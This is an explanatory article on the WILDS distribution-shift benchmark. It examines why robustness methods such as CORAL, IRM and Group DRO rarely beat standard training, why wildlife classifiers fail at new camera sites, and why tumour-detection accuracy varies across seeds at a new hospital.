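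Koh and colleagues used the OOD validation set to choose the stopping point and settings for all four methods. In iWildCam, for example, this set contains photos from 32 additional cameras.

The methods also differed from ERM in how they sampled the data. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO drew equally from every domain, however many examples it had. For CORAL and IRM, this amounts to adding the penalty to a reweighted ERM objective:

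(1/D) Σ_d R_d(θ) + λ · penalty,

where D is the number of training domains. An example from a camera with 10 photos therefore enters training 800 times as often as one from a camera with 8,000. For Group DRO, equal sampling leaves the objective unchanged and makes training more stable.

The CORAL and IRM penalties both require several examples from the same domain. Many of the datasets have too many domains to fit into one minibatch, so for these two methods the program drew a few domains and then, by default, eight examples from each. A minibatch of 32 contained four domains. With this default and iWildCam's batch size of 16, CORAL compares two cameras at a time, using eight photos from each. Eight photos give only a rough estimate of a covariance matrix for about 2,000 features. The default can't have applied to every dataset, since a Py150 minibatch contains only six blocks of code.

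Koh and colleagues treated years as the domains in FMoW and countries as the domains in PovertyMap. However, the official metric is accuracy in the worst region for FMoW and the lower of the urban and rural correlations for PovertyMap, so Group DRO did not directly optimize performance on the groups that determine the score.

### The results

The table shows OOD performance on each dataset's official metric, with standard deviations in parentheses. GlobalWheat has no scores for CORAL and IRM because neither method carries over easily to object detection.

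| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 32.8 (0.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | 28.4 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | 17.9 (0.5) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | – | – |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | 65.6 (1.3) | 66.3 (2.1) |
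| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.9 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

Outside CivilComments, the only method with a higher average score than ERM was CORAL on iWildCam, at 32.8 against 31.0. With three runs per method, this 1.8-point difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real improvement because it is the most favourable of 25 comparisons. CORAL scored slightly lower than ERM on the validation cameras, 37.0 against 37.4, so choosing between them by validation score would have favoured ERM.

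Several of the losses are too small to matter. CORAL trails ERM by 0.6 points on FMoW, 0.01 on PovertyMap and 0.9 points on Amazon, each roughly one standard deviation or less. But on Py150 the methods lose 2.0 to 3.6 points, and the scores hardly vary between runs. IRM's score on iWildCam is less than half of ERM's, and Koh and colleagues suspect that a biased estimate of the penalty is part of the cause.

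### Large losses on cells and molecules

On RxRx1, IRM identified the genetic treatment correctly in 8.2% of cell images from new experimental batches, compared with 29.9% for ERM. But IRM also did badly on the batches it was trained on, as the train-to-train results show.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD as a share of ID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9 | 29.9 | 83 |
| CORAL | 34.0 | 28.4 | 84 |
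| IRM | 9.9 | 8.2 | 83 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 23.0 | 82 |

Models trained with any of the four methods keep about the same share of their accuracy on new batches. With the robustness methods, the models learn the task less well, and what they learn transfers no better. IRM's gap of 1.7 points is much smaller than ERM's 6.0 only because its in-distribution accuracy is so low.

Koh and colleagues point to the mix of cell types as one complication. Each batch contains a single cell type, and the training batches cover four types. CORAL therefore pushes the model toward similar features for batches with different cell types. Group DRO puts more weight on the batches with the highest loss, which are likely to contain U2OS, the hard cell type that is rare in the test set.

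The treatment is even harder to separate from the batch because both can affect cells in the same way. For example, a richer growth medium can make cells multiply, and so can a treatment that activates growth genes. Koh and colleagues warn that such batch effects are often correlated with the biological signal. A method that removes every difference between batches may therefore also remove some of the evidence for the treatment.

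Small samples probably add to the problem. Most treatments occur only once in each training batch, so eight images from one batch will usually show eight different treatments, and few of those will appear among eight images from another batch. Much of the difference that CORAL measures between the two samples then comes from the treatments, which are what the model needs to recognize.

On the molecular dataset OGB-MolPCBA, ERM reached an average precision of 27.2%, compared with 22.4% for Group DRO, 17.9% for CORAL and 15.6% for IRM. CORAL and IRM did worse mostly because they failed to fit the training data. On that data, CORAL reached only 20.0% and IRM 15.9%, even without dropout, while ERM reached 36.1% with half of its units dropped at random. Koh and colleagues found that larger CORAL and IRM penalties made the fit worse.

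They add that these methods are meant for domains with a reasonable number of examples. OGB-MolPCBA has 44,930 training scaffolds with an average of 7.8 molecules each, slightly fewer than the eight examples per domain that the program draws by default. Differences between two groups this small are weak evidence of how scaffolds differ in general, so a model that reduces them loses information about individual molecules.

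### What the tuning chose

On most datasets, the smallest available penalty gave the best validation scores. Koh and colleagues report the IRM weight for seven datasets, and they chose 1, the lowest option, for all seven. For CORAL, they chose 0.1, again the lowest option, on Camelyon17, OGB-MolPCBA, FMoW and PovertyMap. They chose 1 on Amazon and Py150, and 10 on CivilComments. They also describe the CivilComments weight as the lowest value, although it is the highest in the range they say they searched. They don't state the chosen weights for iWildCam and RxRx1.

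When a search ends at the edge of its range, the best value may lie beyond it. Weights below 0.1 for CORAL or below 1 for IRM might have recovered some of the losses, but only by making the methods more like ERM. As the weight approaches zero, both turn into ERM with equal sampling of domains.

Koh and colleagues also tuned ERM on ID validation data, which come from the training domains, and found that the choice of validation data made less difference.

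| Dataset | OOD score, tuned on ID data | OOD score, tuned on OOD data | ID score, tuned on ID data | ID score, tuned on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) | 47.2 (2.0) | 47.0 (1.4) |
| FMoW | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) | 58.0 (0.5) | 57.4 (0.2) |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) | 0.65 (0.03) | 0.62 (0.04) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) | 72.0 (0.0) | 71.9 (0.1) |
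| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) | 75.6 (0.0) | 75.4 (0.4) |

The OOD figures for FMoW and PovertyMap differ slightly from those in the main results. Tuning on OOD rather than ID validation data raised the OOD score by 1.2 points on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW, and made no difference on the other three datasets. The choice of validation data made much difference only on Camelyon17, which is not in this table. These figures are all for ERM, so they don't show how CORAL, IRM or Group DRO would have done with ID validation data.

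Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found the opposite on DomainBed, their collection of seven image datasets. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy when they tuned it on held-out data from the training domains and 63.8% when they tuned it on whole held-out training domains, although about four-fifths of this difference comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST. Koh and colleagues suggest that the results may disagree because DomainBed has fewer domains, some as different as cartoons and photos, and because the two studies followed somewhat different procedures.

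### Were the methods given a fair chance?

ERM had an advantage in the tuning. Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate and regularization to suit ERM, and tried only three settings for CORAL, four for IRM and one for Group DRO. A learning rate that works well for the average loss may work poorly once a penalty changes the objective.

WILDS also tested lower IRM penalties than some other work did. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) chose among weights from 10,000 to 100,000 and, following the original IRM experiments, applied the large penalty only after 190 training steps. Those experiments trained a small two-layer network to tell two classes apart, so the same weights may not suit a large network with hundreds of classes. On every WILDS dataset with a reported choice, a weight of 1 did better in validation than 10, 100 or 1,000. A heavier penalty alone is therefore unlikely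 to have helped, but it might have with a different learning rate or schedule.

Regularization is probably the most important setting for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues got good results with either early stopping or a penalty on large parameters at least a thousand times stronger than usual. Koh and colleagues used early stopping, so they met the main condition for the method to work, but they did not report also trying the stronger penalty.

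OGB-MolPCBA provides a limited test of the objection about unequal tuning, because dropout was chosen separately for each method there. CORAL and IRM still failed to fit the training data. DomainBed provides broader evidence. Its core idea, according to *SAND-mask* (2021), is that results in domain generalization depend heavily on architecture and hyperparameters, so it runs a search for every algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it to compare ERM with eight alternatives, including CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, and found that ERM's average performance was state of the art. Unequal tuning therefore probably does not fully explain the WILDS results, although it may account for some of the larger losses.

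For most datasets, Koh and colleagues did not report results for ERM with equal sampling of domains. This comparison would have helped more than a wider search, because it would have shown how much of each drop in performance came from the penalty and how much from the sampling. On OGB-MolPCBA, for instance, equal sampling gives a molecule far more influence if its scaffold has three molecules than if it has three hundred, and this alone could lower the score.

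The other part of the objection is that these were early methods, and two of them were designed for different problems. CORAL originally used unlabeled data from the target domain, which it didn't have here, and Group DRO was meant for subpopulation shifts. Only IRM was designed for domain generalization, and it scored lowest of the four methods on six of the eight domain generalization and hybrid datasets where Koh and colleagues tested it. They were still optimistic about newer algorithms, partly because most WILDS datasets have many more training domains than earlier benchmarks. Their results are good evidence against replacing ERM with one of these three methods at near-default settings, but much weaker evidence against learning from domain labels in general.

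## Why do wildlife classifiers fail at new camera locations?

A camera trap photographs the same scene, and often the same few species, for months, so a model can learn to expect certain animals against certain backgrounds. This shortcut works at the training cameras but can mislead the model at new ones. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured the resulting drop in accuracy two years before WILDS. Koh and colleagues then built iWildCam, which covers many more cameras and species.

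The dataset has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps in several countries. One of its 182 classes is "empty", which covers about a third of the photos, because wind or warm air can trigger a camera and animals can walk out of view. The most common animals are the ocellated turkey (8% of photos), the great curassow (6%) and the impala (4%). The ten largest classes make up about 69% of the photos. The number of photos per camera also varies widely, from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

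| Set | Cameras | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| ID validation | Training cameras, on other days | 7,314 |
| ID test | Training cameras, on other days | 8,154 |
| OOD validation | 32 new cameras | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 new cameras | 42,791 |

Koh and colleagues kept all photos from one burst in the same set. They also removed test photos of any species missing from the training set, so the OOD score doesn't include errors on unfamiliar species. But *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) lists unfamiliar species and changed backgrounds as reasons accuracy can collapse in a new region.

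### How a model links species to places

Suppose a blurred photo shows either a great curassow or an ocellated turkey. If a model can recognize the camera from the background, Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(curassow | photo) / P(turkey | photo) = [P(appearance | curassow) / P(appearance | turkey)] · [P(curassow | camera) / P(turkey | camera)]

If the animal's appearance fits both species equally well and the camera has photographed 20 curassows for every turkey, "curassow" is the right answer about 95% of the time. Even if the appearance fits a turkey four times as well, a curassow is still five times as likely. At a new camera with a similar background but mostly turkeys, favouring curassows in the same way gives mostly wrong answers. Testing on held-out photos from the training cameras doesn't reveal the problem, because favouring curassows still works there.

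Koh and colleagues suggest that their models overfit to particular species in particular places. They also point to differences in lighting, camera angle, vegetation and colour, but did not test the causes separately.

The 2018 study by Beery and colleagues comes closer to such a test. It used 57,868 photos of 15 animal classes from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. Because the cameras were all in one region, the species stayed largely the same while the backgrounds changed. They trained Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, on photos from ten cameras and tested it on photos from the same ten and from nine others. For the ten training cameras, they trained on photos from even days and tested on photos from odd days, which avoided the seasonal changes in vegetation and animals that a split at a single date would have added.

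The experiment used both whole photos and crops around each animal. Another version gave each burst of photos a single label, the most confident prediction from any of its frames.

| Input | Error at training cameras (%) | Error at new cameras (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 |
| Whole photos in a burst | 17.7 | 34.5 | 16.8 |
| Crop | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 |
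| Crops in a burst | 7.1 | 15.8 | 8.7 |

Cropping removes most of the background and cut the difference in error between familiar and new cameras roughly in half. This supports the idea that models rely on backgrounds. But cropping reduced error by a larger proportion at familiar cameras than at new ones, so error at new cameras was still more than twice as high. A crop keeps the lighting, the viewing angle and some of the vegetation around the animal, any of which could cause the remaining difference.

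Beery and colleagues also considered simpler explanations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras, so it probably didn't cause the loss of accuracy. More photos from the same places helped little. Accuracy on crops from new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training photos, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, although the researchers expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, but a large gap remains.

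### Why macro F1 falls further than accuracy

Koh and colleagues trained the iWildCam baseline, a common image classifier called ResNet-50, for 12 passes through the camera trap photos after pretraining it on ImageNet, a general photo collection. Its macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the ID test set to 31.0 on the OOD test set, but its average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

Rare species can explain a difference like this. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 photos from familiar cameras and 1,000 from new ones. In each set, it mistakes 30 empty photos for turkeys and 30 turkeys for empty photos. It labels every ocelot it misses as empty.

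| Class | Photos in each place | Correct, familiar cameras | Correct, new cameras | F1, familiar cameras | F1, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 600 | 570 | 570 | 0.947 | 0.938 |
| Turkey | 380 | 350 | 350 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Ocelot | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.889 | 0.333 |

The classifier mislabels only twelve more photos, so accuracy falls slightly, from 93.6% to 92.4%. Macro F1 falls from 91.9% to 73.1% because it is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and ocelots count for a third of that average.

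Macro F1 also has a weakness, because it averages over the classes present in the test set, and these differ between sets. If no ocelot had passed the new cameras in this example, macro F1 there would be 93.6%, slightly higher than at the familiar cameras, even though the model would be no better at recognizing ocelots. In iWildCam, a rare species may appear at only the validation cameras or only the test cameras, so part of any difference in macro F1 between the two sets can come from which species are present.

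### What the robustness methods changed

Besides CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, Koh and colleagues tried label reweighting, which gives every class the same total weight in training.

| Method | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 16.0 | 75.7 (0.3) | 71.6 (2.5) |
| CORAL | 43.5 (3.5) | 32.8 (0.1) | 10.7 | 73.7 (0.4) | 73.3 (4.3) |
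| IRM | 22.4 (7.7) | 15.1 (4.9) | 7.3 | 59.9 (8.1) | 59.8 (3.7) |
| Group DRO | 37.5 (1.7) | 23.9 (2.1) | 13.6 | 71.6 (2.7) | 72.7 (2.0) |
| Label reweighting | 42.2 (1.4) | 26.2 (1.4) | 16.0 | 70.8 (1.5) | 68.8 (1.6) |

The gap between performance at familiar and new cameras is 5.3 points smaller for CORAL than for ERM. Only 1.8 of those points come from better performance at new cameras, and the other 3.5 come from worse performance at familiar ones. If CORAL made the model rely less on which animals live where, we would expect some loss at familiar cameras, where that information is useful, but also a clear improvement at new ones, and 1.8 points is a small gain.

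Group DRO's macro F1 was 13.6 points lower at new cameras than at familiar ones, even though its accuracy was slightly higher. Measuring only accuracy would make it look as if Group DRO had solved the problem.

Label reweighting lowered macro F1 on both test sets, even though it might seem well suited to a metric that counts all classes equally. A plausible reason is that a rare species often appears in only a few photos from a few cameras, so giving those photos more weight also strengthens the link between the species and the photos' backgrounds.

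IRM did badly even at the training cameras. Koh and colleagues suspect that the estimate of the penalty is too low for cameras with few photos, because the two batches whose gradients the program multiplies never share a photo. Suppose a camera has only two photos, with gradients of +1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so the penalty should be 0, but the program multiplies +1 by −1 and gets −1. For a camera with N photos whose gradients have variance σ², drawing without replacement makes the estimate too low by

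σ² / (N − 1)

on average. A model can then lower its objective by making the gradients at a small camera more different from each other, which doesn't help it recognize animals. The error is tiny for a camera with thousands of photos, but IRM samples all cameras equally often, including those with only a handful. Koh and colleagues note that this explanation needs further investigation.

### How much of the gap comes from the shift?

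Some of the measured errors come from wrong labels. A few ecologists give every frame in a burst the same species, even if the animal has left or the frame is dark, while others label frame by frame. If a model correctly calls such a frame empty, the evaluation counts this as a mistake, so label noise limits the score any model can reach. Koh and colleagues state that the noise affects the ID and OOD data equally. If so, it lowers both scores but doesn't explain the gap between them.

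Differences in the share of empty photos make accuracy hard to compare between sets of cameras. The 32 OOD validation cameras have a smaller share of empty photos than the 48 test cameras, and ERM's accuracy was lower there, at 62.7% compared with 71.6%. Its macro F1 was higher at the validation cameras, at 37.4 compared with 31.0. Even at the training cameras, accuracy fell from 82.5% on the ID validation photos to 75.7% on the ID test photos, although the two sets differ only in which random days they cover. That 6.8-point difference is larger than the 4.1-point drop from the ID test photos to the new test cameras, so the drop is weak evidence that the shift harms accuracy.

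The evidence from macro F1 is much stronger. It dropped by 16.0 points at the test cameras, while the two ID sets differ by only 1.8 points. The size of the drop is less certain, since it was only 9.6 points at the validation cameras. However, Koh and colleagues also used those cameras to choose the model's settings.

A mixed-to-test comparison would help settle the matter, but Koh and colleagues relied on randomly dividing the cameras to make the sets about equally hard.

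Results on the 2018 photos are a reason for some caution about that assumption. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested several models on photos cropped to the animal, taken from the two groups of cameras that Beery and colleagues had drawn at random. Three of the models had not trained on photos from either group: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and its relatives Long-CLIP and BioCLIP.

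| Model | Trained on the familiar cameras? | Accuracy at familiar cameras (%) | Accuracy at new cameras (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 39.1 | 34.7 | 4.5 |
| Long-CLIP | No | 42.4 | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| BioCLIP | No | 21.1 | 14.5 | 6.6 |
| CLIP with an adapter | Yes | 79.5 | 69.1 | 10.4 |
| WildCLIP | Yes | 91.7 | 84.5 | 7.2 |

All the cameras were new to the first three models, yet they also did worse on the second group. That group's photos are therefore probably harder to classify, or contain more of the species these models confuse. The models differ too much in overall accuracy for us to simply subtract 5 points from the other gaps. But some of the drop in accuracy that researchers have measured on this dataset since 2018 probably comes from the difficulty of the photos rather than the change of cameras. iWildCam has 48 test cameras, so an unusually hard set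 is less likely there, but still possible.

### Animal detectors and bursts of photos

Detecting an animal generalizes to new cameras better than identifying its species. Beery and colleagues trained object detectors to draw a box around each animal without identifying the species. Average precision fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to about 71% at new ones. It was about 85% at both when they used the most confident detection in each burst, because an animal that is blurred or hidden in one frame is often clear in the next. The detectors still had trouble with the hardest animals. At the confidence threshold needed to find 95% of all animals, only 1% of the boxes were correct.

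These results suggest dividing the work between two models. In 2019, Beery and colleagues proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training a classifier for each region on a smaller set of labelled photos. The detector became MegaDetector, which many wildlife projects now use to discard empty photos and crop the rest.

The top entrants in the 2020 iWildCam competition used MegaDetector and grouped photos into bursts. Koh and colleagues left MegaDetector out of their baselines partly because its training data are not public, which prevents controlled experiments on how it learned. The other reason was that a method that doesn't need boxes drawn around animals would be more widely useful, since boxes are expensive to draw and far more photos have only a species label. The baselines also treat each photo separately, although they note that taking the median prediction across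 a burst can improve results. They welcomed leaderboard entries that used MegaDetector or bursts, but listed those with MegaDetector separately.

This makes sense for a benchmark of training algorithms, but it means the OOD score of 31.0 probably understates what an ecologist could have achieved with the tools available in 2021. Since then, researchers working on iWildCam have tried newer algorithms, larger pretrained models and training photos with swapped backgrounds.

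### Tests at other sites

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four models on 31,131 photos from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA combines MegaDetector with a classifier trained on 52,292 photos from elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. YOLOv10x and YOLO26x were trained on the same regional photos, but they find and name animals in a single step. Google's SpeciesNet also uses MegaDetector, with a worldwide classifier trained on more than 65 million photos.

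| Model | Photos in which it found an animal (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4 | 90.1 |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| YOLO26x | 75.5 | 54.7 |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7 | 53.0 |

The YOLO models missed the animal in about a quarter of the photos. When they detected one, they classified it correctly 72% of the time. Fergus attributes their lower scores to the single-step design, since the regional training data were the same. However, MegaDetector was also trained on millions of photos from other projects, so the extra data may matter as much as the design.

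SpeciesNet's low score is partly due to how it was scored. It named a species in only 57% of the photos, but it was right in 93.6% of those cases. In another 31.7% of the photos, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because the system he was testing alerts rangers to particular species. If the broader labels counted as correct, SpeciesNet would score about 85%.

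DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy stayed between 89% and 91% in desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one kind of background. However, the test was easier than iWildCam in some respects, because it had no empty photos and included only species on DeepFaune-SSA's list or their close relatives. Fergus also developed three of the four models. His earlier paper, *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), cites a less favourable evaluation of several AI platforms on their users' own photos. The platforms generally found a low to moderate share of the photos of each species, and most users would still have had to check the predictions.

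Moving to another continent can cause much larger losses. Santamaria and colleagues trained a small adapter for CLIP on photos from the Serengeti in Tanzania. The resulting model scored 84.8% on other Serengeti photos and 16.2% on the new-camera photos from the American Southwest. Much of this drop comes from the change of species, so it doesn't measure the effect of location alone. But CLIP without the adapter scored 34.7% on the same American photos, so training on Serengeti photos made the model worse on them.

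Average results can also hide large differences between cameras. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images of a very wide range of species, at 546 cameras from 17 datasets. The model received crops of the animals and a list of the species expected at each camera. Without further training, its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The paper lists predicting whether the model will do well at a new camera as an open problem.

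Training a classifier on labelled photos from the new camera can make it less accurate there. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's photos into periods of about a month or longer, trained BioCLIP 2 on everything up to the end of one period, and tested it on the next. Ordinary training lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras for which they report detailed results, and the average fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to the small and uneven samples of each species, and to changes in the animals and the background from one period to the next. When they updated only a small part of the model and corrected for the uneven samples, the average rose to 82.2%, although five of the 20 cameras still did worse than without this training.

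A camera's past images can therefore be a poor guide to its later ones. iWildCam's ID score doesn't measure this because the training and ID test days are randomly interleaved. An ecologist who used the baseline model at its training cameras in a later season might well score below the 47.0 reported for familiar locations.

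## Why are tumour detection results unstable at a new hospital?

Koh and colleagues trained the same tumour detector ten times, changing only the random seed. On slides from a new hospital, the ten models averaged 70.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Later experiments suggest that much of this instability involves colour. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and the training data don't determine how much a model should rely on colour to recognize a tumour.

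### Slides, patches and hospitals

The task in Camelyon17 is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists look at thin slices of lymph node on glass slides, and a scanner can turn each slide into an image of several gigabytes. Koh and colleagues cut 50 of these images, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, into 455,954 patches of 96 by 96 pixels.

A patch counts as tumour if pathologists marked at least one pixel of tumour in its central 32 by 32 pixels. The outer pixels only provide context. Half of the patches in each set count as tumour, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

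| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The ID patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so the ID score measures accuracy on other parts of those slides, not on new slides from the same hospitals. Some of the 22.9-point gap between ID and OOD accuracy may therefore come from testing on new slides rather than at a new hospital.

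### How staining changes an image

Unstained tissue is nearly transparent, so laboratories usually dye it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. The resulting colours depend on the dye concentration, the laboratory's procedure and the scanner, as Hong (2026) explains in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*. *Semantic Segmentation-Driven Image-Level Diagnosis of Liver Cancers* (2026) also lists slice thickness and the mix of patients as sources of variation. Koh and colleagues cite earlier research in which staining was the main way these slides differed between hospitals.

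The Beer-Lambert law describes how a dye darkens an image. For one dye and one colour of light,

I = I₀ · exp(−w·h),

where I₀ is the light that enters the tissue, I is the light that comes out, h is the amount of dye, and w is how strongly the dye absorbs that colour. If a laboratory uses 1.5 times as much dye, the fraction of light that gets through is the old fraction raised to the power 1.5.

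Suppose that at the training hospitals, normal tissue lets through 50% of red light and tumour tissue lets through 30%, because its nuclei are larger and more crowded. A model could separate the two with a cut-off at 40%. At a hospital that uses 1.5 times as much dye, the fractions fall to 35% and 16%. Both are below the cut-off, so the model labels every patch as tumour and its accuracy drops to 50%. A model that relied on the shape of the nuclei could be just as accurate at the training hospitals and stay accurate at the new one.

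### The results over ten seeds

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, without pretraining. In each run, they made up to five passes through the training patches and kept the version that did best at the validation hospital. The random seed determined the model's starting parameters and the order of the patches.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the validation hospital (%) | Accuracy at the test hospital (%) |
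|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations across the ten runs. The standard error of the ERM average at the test hospital is 6.4/√10, or about 2.0 points. For the difference between two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n runs each, the standard error is

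√((s₁² + s₂²) / n).

For ERM and Group DRO, the standard error of the difference is √((6.4² + 7.3²)/10), or 3.1 points. The table compares each method's deficit with its standard error, then repeats the comparison for a hypothetical three runs with the same averages and standard deviations.

| Method | Points below ERM | Standard error, ten seeds | Deficit in standard errors, ten seeds | Deficit in standard errors, three seeds |
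|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| IRM | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| CORAL | 10.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

There is strong evidence that CORAL did worse than ERM at this hospital, but only suggestive evidence that IRM did. The difference between Group DRO and ERM is well within the noise.

At the validation hospital, ERM had the lowest average accuracy of the four methods, and CORAL and IRM tied for the highest. The differences are at most 1.3 points and could be due to chance. But anyone choosing a method by validation accuracy would have picked CORAL or IRM, the two that did worst at the test hospital.

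### What three seeds would have hidden

On Camelyon17, using only three runs, as most WILDS datasets do, would often have been misleading. CORAL scored 10.8 points below ERM, but with three runs that gap would have been only 1.9 standard errors, short of the 2.8 that a standard significance test requires. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported averages and standard deviations, Group DRO would beat ERM in about 37% of three-run comparisons, and IRM would in about 15%.

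Three runs can also make the results look more stable than they are. If the true standard deviation is 6.4 points, the standard deviation across three runs has about a 22% chance of being below 3.2 points. With ten runs, the chance is about 1%. Koh and colleagues therefore asked that leaderboard entries for this dataset use ten seeds.

Ten seeds are still too few to detect small improvements. Researchers would need about 200 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.9 points. If a new method beats ERM by two or three points over ten seeds, the difference may be due to chance.

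Some pathology results are less noisy. *Nanopath* (2026) describes two pretrained pathology models, each trained with three seeds, whose composite scores of 0.62 and 0.65 had standard deviations of at most 0.002. That score combines several tasks, though, so it gives little indication of how much accuracy would vary at a single unseen hospital.

### Good models that validation data can't identify

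Some of the ten ERM models did well at both familiar and new hospitals. If their scores follow a bell curve, we would expect the best of the ten to reach about 80% at the test hospital and the worst about 60%. An engineer who could recognize the best one in advance would gain about 10 points over the average without a new training method.

Koh and colleagues conclude that one can't reliably tell from the training and validation data alone which models will do well at the test hospital. They plotted each model's accuracy at the validation hospital against its accuracy at the test hospital, and found that accuracy varied far more at the test hospital. This is partly because they stopped each training run at its best validation score, which makes the validation scores more alike.

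ID data are an even poorer guide.

| Data used to choose settings and stopping point | ID accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the test hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |
| OOD validation | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |

If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the 4.5-point drop at the test hospital is about 1.8 standard errors, so the evidence for it is moderate.

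A few labels from the new hospital would probably solve the selection problem. On Camelyon17, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.9987 between models' accuracy on 1% of the test-hospital data (fewer than 1,000 patches) and their accuracy on the rest. With 850 patches, chance adds an error of about 1.6 points to a model's measured accuracy, which is small compared with the differences between models. However, the sample came from the same ten slides as the rest of the test data, so labels from a few slides might predict accuracy on the hospital's other slides less well.

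### Underspecification

The ID-selected models are an example of underspecification. A learning problem is underspecified if the training data and procedure allow many models that perform about equally well in-distribution but differently on new data. The standard deviation of the ten models' scores was 0.1 points at the training hospitals but 4.9 points at the test hospital. In the staining example, a model that relies on colour and one that relies on the shape of nuclei would both fit the training data, and the seed could affect which model training produces.

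Koh and colleagues looked for the same pattern across WILDS and did not find it in general. They left out Amazon and CivilComments, where the OOD score depends on a small part of the test data and so naturally varies more. On the other eight datasets, they report an average standard deviation of 2.6 points for OOD performance and 2.0 for ID performance, although the rounded figures in their results table average 2.2 and 2.1. They suggest that having varied training domains and using OOD validation data may have reduced the problem.

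On Camelyon17, the standard deviation of accuracy is almost as large at the training hospitals (ID, 5.2 points) as at the new hospital (OOD, 6.4 points), but only because WILDS chose when to stop training by accuracy at another hospital. Accuracy at that hospital sometimes peaked while the model was still inaccurate at the training hospitals. When the stopping point is chosen by ID accuracy instead, the ID standard deviation almost disappears, but the OOD one remains.

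PovertyMap also strongly affects the averages, and its standard deviations reflect differences between test countries as well as between runs. Without PovertyMap and Camelyon17, the average standard deviation is about 0.9 points for both ID and OOD performance. Seed variation is therefore a serious problem on Camelyon17, but the remaining six datasets show little sign of it.

Adding data from the test hospital raised accuracy without making it more stable. In the mixed-to-test check with one added slide, average accuracy on the other nine test slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9% (about 3.2 standard errors). But the standard deviation also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points, and some runs still seem to gain little from the added slide.

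### Can higher ID accuracy come at the expense of OOD accuracy?

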